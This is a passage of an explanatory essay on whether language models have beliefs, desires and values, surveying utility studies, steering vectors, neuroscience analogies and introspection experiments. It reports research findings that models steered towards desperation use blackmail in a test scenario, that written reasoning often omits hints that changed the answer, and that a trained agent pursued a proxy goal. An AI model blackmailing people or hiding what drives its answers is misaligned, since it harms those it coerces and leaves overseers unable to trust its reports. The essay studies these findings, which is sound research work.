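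Larger models were also more decisive, and utilities predicted their choices better. Linear probes could predict the utilities from the models' activations. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. Some preferences were disturbing. GPT-4o's choices implied it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, although the paper notes that the model may deny this preference if asked directly.

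These utilities describe preferences, one of the three senses of "value". They don't show that GPT-4o holds a moral conviction about Japan.

### Changing the question

One criticism is that a model's preferences depend on how a question is asked. *From Stability to Inconsistency* (2025) found that asking moral questions in several phrasings revealed inconsistencies that a single phrasing would hide. Mazeika and colleagues anticipated this criticism and translated their questions into other languages, added typing errors, reworded them, relabelled the options and embedded the questions in software logs. They report these checks for two models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, and the utilities of both stayed much the same.

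*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) tested larger changes by having five models make the choices as part of a task, such as writing a news article, a Reddit post or a video blog script. The order of the 50 outcomes stayed broadly the same, but the rates at which models traded one outcome for another changed by a median factor of 2.47. If a model treated one life in one country as worth two in another, a change of that size would make it worth about five, or less than one.

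Some of the shifts could occur even if the models' preferences are stable, just as a ghostwriter picks different examples for a newspaper and a video blog without wanting different things. But answering a bare question with "A" or "B" is also a task, so this explanation casts doubt on the original results too. When the five models ranked countries, they favoured the Global North more in their answers to the bare question than on average across tasks.

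Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, changed the outcomes instead. They took 100 outcomes from Mazeika's list and wrote three better and three worse versions of each, much like A and A+. They then had models choose between each of the seven versions and 30 other statements. As an outcome improves, a coherent model should never become less likely to choose it over the same statement. On average, models met this standard in only 59.5% of cases. The models could tell which versions were better, since they chose the better one about 97% of the time when comparing two versions directly.

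The standard is very strict, since a single dip from 50% to 48% counts as a failure. On a looser measure, the choices rose almost steadily. But the standard would also pass a model that always rejected an outcome, however good it became. So it would be wrong to conclude that 40% of a model's preferences are incoherent.

The results cast doubt on the claim that larger models are more coherent. GPT-5.4 met the standard in 41% of cases and the smaller GPT-5.4 mini in 54%. Letting the models reason first raised these figures to 59% and 74%, though it made another model, GLM-4.5, less coherent. Ajayi and colleagues caution that developers often train small models to imitate larger ones, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of size.

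Together, these studies show that models have broad preferences that survive a good deal of rewording, but that the exact utilities depend on what the model is doing. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026), which covers 106 models, reports that advanced models converge on a concentrated and idealised core of values. This is compatible with unstable exchange rates between values, since two people can both value honesty and kindness and still disagree, or change their minds, about how much of one to give up for the other.

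### Preferring an outcome and working for it

Stalnaker's test requires a system to act in ways that it believes will promote what it wants. Choosing "A" in a questionnaire is an action, but it doesn't bring A about. Zhou and Ackerman (2026) came closer to applying Stalnaker's test in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*.

Researchers first measured the preferences of seven models and fitted utilities that predicted 94% of held-out choices. Then they had the models write essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and translate from Chinese. They told each model that if its work won a competition, a sponsor would fund a certain outcome, which the model had ranked either high or low. Other models judged pairs of entries without knowing which outcome was attached to each.

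Work the models wrote for an outcome they preferred won 51.2% of the comparisons, which is no better than chance. The models could have done better, because work written after an explicit instruction to try hard beat work without one 76.8% of the time.

The models may not have believed that a sponsor would pay. If so, we couldn't infer anything about their desires from their lack of effort, because Stalnaker's test concerns what they would do given their beliefs. But disbelief probably isn't the whole explanation, because when the sponsor was going to fund something harmful, the models' work won only 40.5% of comparisons with work written for a competition with no sponsor. They may have learned to hold back whenever a request looks harmful, which wouldn't require them to care about the outcome.

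Models' preferences predict some of their behaviour. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (2026), Slama, Souly and colleagues studied five models. According to Zhou and Ackerman's summary, the models' preferences matched their advice about donations and what they refused to do, but had mixed effects or none on how well they performed tasks. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) used preferences fitted to models' answers to predict how games would end. Its predictions were most consistently wrong about how much money the model itself would end up with. A model's stated preferences are therefore a better guide to its advice than to what it will work for.

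### Why the training reward doesn't settle it

Engineers choose the reward used to train a model, but that may not tell them what the model wants. To turn a text predictor into a chatbot, they usually have a program score its answers, often with a second network that predicts human ratings, and train the model to give high-scoring ones.

But agents with different goals can earn the same reward. In 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues described an agent they had rewarded for reaching a coin in a video game. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end, because it had learned to go right rather than to reach the coin.

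A chatbot could similarly earn high ratings because it aims to help people, because it aims to please whoever is reading, or because it has a habit of writing long and confident answers. These explanations predict different behavior only in some situations, such as when the helpful answer would annoy the reader. Mazeika and colleagues also warn against confusing the network that scores a model's answers with the model's own values.

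Some writers compare this reward to dopamine, and the comparison works well for learning. Many training methods compare the reward with a prediction of it and strengthen whatever led to a better result than predicted, much as dopamine neurons seem to signal prediction errors. The comparison fails for a finished model because the weights normally stay fixed and no reward arrives, whereas dopamine continues to affect what people do from moment to moment, as shown by the patients who gamble while taking Parkinson's medication. In addition, most of a language model's training consists of predicting text, with no reward of this kind.

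Even where the comparison holds, it doesn't imply that a model wants reward. Dopamine may have helped Ana learn the way to the pharmacy, but she goes there because she wants medicine.

### Directions for traits and emotions

Researchers can also look for something like motivation in a model's activations. In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere studied malice, flattery and a tendency to make things up. For each trait, they compared a model's activations when it displayed the trait with its activations when it didn't. The difference gave them a direction, which they called a persona vector. Steering a model along one of these directions made it show more of that trait.

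In 2026, Anthropic researchers reported directions for emotion concepts, such as desperation and calm, in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Steering the model towards a positive emotion while it read an option made it more likely to choose that option. Steering it towards desperation made it more likely to use blackmail in a test scenario. The researchers call these states functional emotions and don't claim that the model feels them.

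Steering can change a model's choices about money too. Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) found that most models preferred to split money equally in simple games, and that they were more averse to inequality than people in similar experiments. Learned steering directions shifted these choices, but so did describing the game differently.

Steering is more like a drug than a reward, because it changes what the model does now without changing its weights. Citalopram changed how much money a shock was worth to people, but the change didn't show why they cared about shocks or money. Similarly, steering with a desperation direction can affect whether a model resorts to blackmail, but it doesn't show what, if anything, the model is desperate to achieve. Steering does show that these internal states influence choices, which a questionnaire can't.

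### Goldstein and Levinstein's verdict

Goldstein and Levinstein think it is an open question whether models have desires and intentions. They reject the argument that a model can't act because it only produces text, since a person who could act only by typing could still want things. They also find coding agents hard to dismiss, because these agents often write out a plan and then follow it, which looks like having an intention.

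Intention requires more than a written plan. Friedman and Duede list marks of intention such as commitment, meaning that an intention resists reconsideration and fits with the system's other intentions. They discuss work by the philosopher Williams, who studied internal representations that make a model carry out a task after it has seen a few examples. Williams argues that these representations have some marks of intention, including abstract content, but not all.

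Goldstein and Levinstein give several reasons to doubt that language model agents have desires and values. Users set the agents' goals, each session usually starts without memories of earlier ones, and training may produce a patchwork of tendencies instead of a unified set of goals. The first reason seems the weakest, because employees also get their goals from other people. But an employee usually has another reason to adopt those goals, such as wanting to be paid, and it isn't clear that a model does.

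They think instability may be the most serious problem, because a small change in the prompt can make a model behave very differently. One reply is that each conversation produces a separate agent with its own desires, so an agent that wants to win at chess today needn't have anything in common with one that wrote poetry yesterday. Another is that a single goal, such as pleasing the user, explains all the different behaviour. The second reply may be hard to test, because almost anything a chatbot does could count as an attempt to please someone. Researchers would need cases in which pleasing the user and doing what the user asked require different actions.

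## Is a network easier to understand than a brain?

An engineer can run the same conversation with a chatbot a thousand times, changing one word each time, to find out whether it is trying to please its user or to do what the user asked. Nobody can do this with Ana, because once she has read a new notice on the pharmacy door, a scientist can't reset her brain to see what she would have done without reading it. In the drug experiments, researchers had to compare different people, or the same people on different days.

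The engineer can also record every weight and activation, while brain decoders work from blood flow or from electrodes that pick up only some of the neurons. She can set any activation to any value and leave the rest alone. If she fixes the random numbers used to choose each token, the model will give the same reply every time, apart from occasional differences caused by rounding.

She can do all this only if she has the weights. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) explain that they couldn't directly repeat an experiment on one of Anthropic's Claude models, because nobody outside the company has access to it, so they used other models.

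### What Omar knows without looking inside

Omar knows a lot about what Ana believes without having examined her brain. If she looks at the clock at half past five and grabs her coat, he can guess that she thinks something is about to close. Because he lives in the same town, speaks the same language, and gets tired and hungry as she does, he can imagine himself in her place and expect to be roughly right. Lewis relied on something similar when he assumed that Karl reasons from evidence much as we do.

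A language model shares our language, but not our bodies or our way of life, so we can infer less from the same evidence. If Ana jumps when she finds the door locked, we can infer that she expected it to be open, because people rarely fake that reaction. A model may write "I'm surprised" because people write this in similar conversations. A model's mistakes are also harder to predict. If Omar can explain how eclipses work, Ana can assume that a friendly chat won't persuade him that the Earth is flat, but she couldn't have assumed this about some of the models of 2025.

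We have far better access to a network than to a brain, but far less background knowledge to interpret what we find. How much can we learn from access alone?

### A chip with nothing hidden

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tried standard neuroscience methods on a system that engineers already understood completely, the MOS 6502 chip used in early home computers such as the Apple I. Others had photographed the chip under a microscope, worked out how its 3,510 transistors were connected, and built a simulation that could run Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. The simulation gave the state of every transistor at every moment.

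Jonas and Kording disabled the transistors one at a time, as a neuroscientist might damage parts of a brain, and checked whether each game still started. Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, and 200 others each stopped two. Another 186 each stopped just one game, but this doesn't show that those transistors are specialized for that game. If all three games did sums when they started, but only Donkey Kong's sums involved carrying a digit in a particular place, disabling the transistor that handles this carry would stop only Donkey Kong, even though the transistor's function is general arithmetic.

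Recording the transistors' activity was also misleading. Some transistors switched on at rates that closely followed the brightness of the most recently displayed pixel, but they had no direct role in setting that brightness. Another method reduced the activity of all the transistors to six patterns. Some of these matched real signals, such as the chip's clock, but the method didn't show what those signals were for. None of the methods led to the description that engineering students learn, in which the chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, perhaps by adding two stored numbers.

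Jonas and Kording had the chip's complete wiring diagram and could predict everything it would do next by running the simulation. But their methods didn't supply concepts such as "instruction" and "adder". They remark that if they had known the chip contained adders, they could have searched for them. Similarly, simple probes of Othello-GPT did poorly at finding "black" pieces but well at finding "mine" in the same kind of activations. An engineer looking for beliefs in a language model can read every number in it, but may not know which concepts to look for.

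Jonas and Kording agree that we should be careful about generalising from the 6502 chip to the brain. A small team designed the chip over a few years, and a single fault can ruin it. Brains evolved and can often work around damage, and a typical neuron has vastly more inputs than a transistor. But Jonas and Kording think many of the differences should make the chip easier to understand, since it is small, has only one type of transistor and does nothing at random.

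This is a good reply to someone who thinks the methods failed because the chip was too complicated. It is less convincing if the methods depend on features that brains have and chips lack. Averaging the activity of a region, for example, makes more sense if neighbouring cells do related work. The study shows that these methods can produce impressive results about a system while missing how it works, and that more data won't necessarily reveal the mistake. It doesn't show that the methods fail on brains. It is also unclear how far the lesson applies to language models, because they resemble brains in some of the relevant ways, such as learning and having units with many inputs.

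### Why brain data need behaviour

Krakauer, Ghazanfar and colleagues (2017), in *Neuroscience Needs Behavior*, criticise the microprocessor study for a different reason. Each "behaviour" was ten seconds of a game starting up, with nobody playing. They doubt that recording a whole game would have helped, because the researchers still wouldn't have known which patterns in the data mattered. An engineer who wanted to copy the machine would first study the game, noting how the figures move, what changes the score and what the joystick does, and then look for the parts of the chip responsible.

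Krakauer and colleagues' best example is how barn owls locate sounds in the dark. A sound from the left reaches the left ear slightly before the right. In 1948, Lloyd Jeffress proposed that a brain could measure this gap by delaying the signals from the ears by various amounts and sending them to cells that respond when two signals arrive together. If a sound reaches the left ear 0.1 milliseconds early, the cell that responds is one whose signal from the left ear takes 0.1 milliseconds longer to arrive. The position of the active cell indicates where the sound came from. Researchers later found much the same arrangement in owls. Krakauer and colleagues find it hard to imagine that anyone would have understood this arrangement from recordings and anatomy alone. But knowing the problem isn't enough to tell how a given brain solves it, since gerbils locate sounds by a different method.

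They make a similar point about dopamine. People with Parkinson's disease move slowly because they have lost dopamine cells, and medication partly restores their speed. This identifies a cause but doesn't explain why less dopamine makes people slow. Experiments on patients' movements suggested that they lose some of their unconscious motivation to move fast, because effort and accuracy affect their choice of speed differently. Other researchers then found cells in mice whose activity tracked how vigorously the mice moved, and suppressing those cells made the mice move less vigorously. A chemist who measured only dopamine would have missed the part of the explanation about what movement is worth to the patient.

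Friedman and Duede apply this argument to language models, and suggest that even perfect access to a model's internals may be neither necessary nor sufficient for telling whether it has desires. That seems right as a warning against relying on probes alone, but researchers don't always have to study behaviour first. Bürger and colleagues found their second truth-related direction by examining activations, and it is hard to see how anyone could have found it from the models' answers.

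### What would a network's chemistry be?

A model's closest physical counterpart to brain chemistry, in the broad sense of "chemistry", is the state of the chips that run it. Nobody looks for beliefs there, because the same model can run on different kinds of chip, and engineers already know which numbers the chips' electrical states represent. Comparing the brain with those numbers is more useful.

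Weights and synapses both last, change with learning, and determine how strongly one unit affects another. But a weight is a single number, while a synapse contains many kinds of protein and can strengthen or weaken within seconds. A model's weights stay the same throughout a conversation, yet the model can still use what it reads. Suppose a user pastes in a notice saying that the pharmacy now closes at seven. Fifty messages later, the model can still answer "seven", because the notice is part of its input and the software normally keeps the activations computed from it. If Ana remembered the notice after an afternoon of thinking about other things, her synapses would presumably have changed. Chalmers places dispositional attitudes in the weights, but any belief the model had about the closing time would exist only in the conversation.

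A network's activations and a brain's neural firing are both brief activity that depends on the input. But the network computes its activations in a fixed sequence for each token, and the time each step takes doesn't affect the result. Neurons fire in continuous time, and small differences in timing can carry information, as they do in owls. Ana's brain also stays active while she waits for a reply, whereas a language model computes nothing between messages. If occurrent beliefs are activity, the model has none during that time.

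**Steering and neuromodulation.** Nothing in a standard language model corresponds closely to dopamine or serotonin. Steering is the nearest equivalent because it affects many units at once. But experimenters can choose a steering direction that represents something as specific as bread, whereas no dose of dopamine would make Ana think of bread in particular. Neuromodulators also often change how strongly a neuron responds to its inputs, while steering adds the same amount regardless of the input. Finally, brains release dopamine themselves in response to events, while experimenters add a steering vector from outside the model.

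**Sampling temperature and neuromodulation.** Temperature is a setting that makes a model's choice of words more or less random. The network gives each possible next token a score *z*, and the software turns the scores into probabilities:

P(token *i*) = exp(*zᵢ*/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*zⱼ*/*T*)

Suppose the only candidates are "six" and "seven", and the score for "six" is higher by 2. At a temperature *T* of 1, the model writes "six" 88% of the time, compared with 73% at 2 and 98% at 0.5. Raising the temperature resembles the effect of sulpiride, which made people's choices more erratic in the trust game. But temperature takes effect only after the network has computed its scores, so it can't change how the model processes the notice. It can affect later processing only by changing which words are written. Neuromodulators, by contrast, act while the brain is still working on the problem.

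These differences limit what we can learn about models from drug experiments. If citalopram changes how people weigh pain against money, it doesn't follow that any setting in a language model has the same effect. Still, we would learn as little about a model's beliefs from its temperature settings as we learn about Ana's from her dopamine level.

### Asking people

The easiest way for Omar to find out when Ana thinks the pharmacy closes is to ask her. People are usually good at reporting beliefs like this, but much worse at explaining what caused their judgments. In a study Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and strongly favoured the pair on the far right. When asked why, none mentioned the pair's position, and nearly all denied that it could have mattered.

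People can also fail to notice that someone has swapped the outcome of their choice, which is called choice blindness. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) points this out in a discussion of self-reports. In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs and asked which face was more attractive. They then used a card trick to hand over the other photograph and asked people to explain their choice. People missed most of the swaps and gave reasons for choices they hadn't made. One man said he liked earrings, although the woman he had picked wasn't wearing any.

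Ana may still be reliable about closing times. According to one philosophical account that Singh and colleagues mention, people find out whether they believe something by considering whether it is true. If Omar asks Ana whether she believes the pharmacy closes at six, she thinks about the pharmacy and doesn't need to inspect her own mind. A language model might answer the same way, and its answer could then be good evidence of what it takes to be true, even if it can't introspect. But this works only if the model answers sincerely, so someone who suspects it of lying will want other evidence.

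### Asking models

Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether models can detect changes to their own activations. To get a direction for a concept such as bread, he took a model's activations for the word "bread" and subtracted its average activations for other words. He then told the model that researchers could inject "thoughts" into it, added the direction to its activations on some trials, and asked whether it noticed anything.

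At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 detected the injection and named the concept about 20% of the time. It had to report the injection before mentioning the concept, so it couldn't have inferred the answer from its own words. The standard Claude models made no false reports in 100 trials without an injection. A correct report is therefore strong evidence of an injection, but the lack of one is only weak evidence against it. If half of all trials contain an injection, so do about 44% of the trials without a correct report (0.4/0.9).

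Another of Lindsey's experiments resembles choice blindness. He asked the model for the first word that came to mind when it read a sentence, but inserted an unrelated word, such as "bread", as its answer. When he asked whether it had meant to say "bread", it usually called the word an accident. If he also injected the concept of bread into its earlier activations, it often accepted the word as intended, and sometimes invented a reason for it. Without the injection, the model did better than Johansson's volunteers, but its task was easier because an unrelated word is more conspicuous than a slightly different face.

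Later studies confirm that some models can detect injections, but suggest that they detect less than Lindsey's successes seem to show. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) tested two large open models with 821 concepts. Depending on the layer, Qwen3 reported an injection in up to 54% of its coherent replies, but named the right concept in at most 14%. Of the wrong concepts it named, 75% were "apple". It seems to have detected that something was odd without identifying what. Lederman and Mahowald compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's view that people may sense that something has happened in their minds and then make up the details. At one setting, Qwen3 also reported 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands, though it reported injected thoughts more often.

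Small models may not detect injections at all. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) found that injections made a model with 8 billion weights more inclined to say "yes" to everything, including whether humans can breathe underwater. Larger models seem to have a real detection mechanism. Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, traced it in Gemma 3 27B, where some components promote the answer "no" by default and others suppress them when something disturbs the activations. Naming the injected concept depends on largely separate mechanisms. Detection appeared only after the training that turns a text-completer into a chatbot. That training may also hide the ability, because removing a direction linked to refusing requests raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false reports from 0 to 7.3%. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study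 of Language Model Introspection*, found two small groups of attention heads with distinct roles in such reports across three families of models.

A model can have a mechanism for detecting disturbances without monitoring its own thoughts. Singh and colleagues added trials in which nothing was injected, but the prompt pushed the model towards a concept. Four open models often reported injections in these trials, even after instructions about the difference. They also point out that a simple program could print "my activations were altered" whenever some measure of the activations passed a threshold. The program would often be right, but nobody would say it was introspecting.

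Singh and colleagues raise a similar doubt about the study by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, in which models classified how prominent an answer was in their own activations. Singh's team trained a simple classifier on only the initial representations of two names in each question, such as "France" and "Rome", and it did at least as well as the models. The models' success is therefore no longer good evidence that they monitor their beliefs, although this result doesn't prove that they relied on the names.

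*A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) concludes from earlier work that performance depends on the task and on how researchers intervene. Most of the injection experiments use single concepts, and Lindsey leaves open whether the method would work with whole propositions. Reporting an injected thought about bread doesn't show that a model can report a belief about when the bakery closes.

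### Written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, which looks like a more detailed self-report. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested how much this reasoning leaves out. They gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint, such as a note that a professor favoured a certain answer. When the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning about 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 about 39%. Newer models may mention such hints more or less often, but these results show that reasoning can look complete and still omit what changed the answer.

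A model's explanation of how it reached a correct answer can also be wrong. In 2025, Anthropic researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One set of components estimated the approximate total while another computed the last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described carrying the one, as schoolchildren learn to do. Like the shoppers' reasons for choosing their stockings, this explanation was plausible but wrong. Nisbett and Wilson could tell that the shoppers' reasons were wrong because the stockings were identical, whereas the Anthropic researchers could compare the model's explanation with the calculation inside it.
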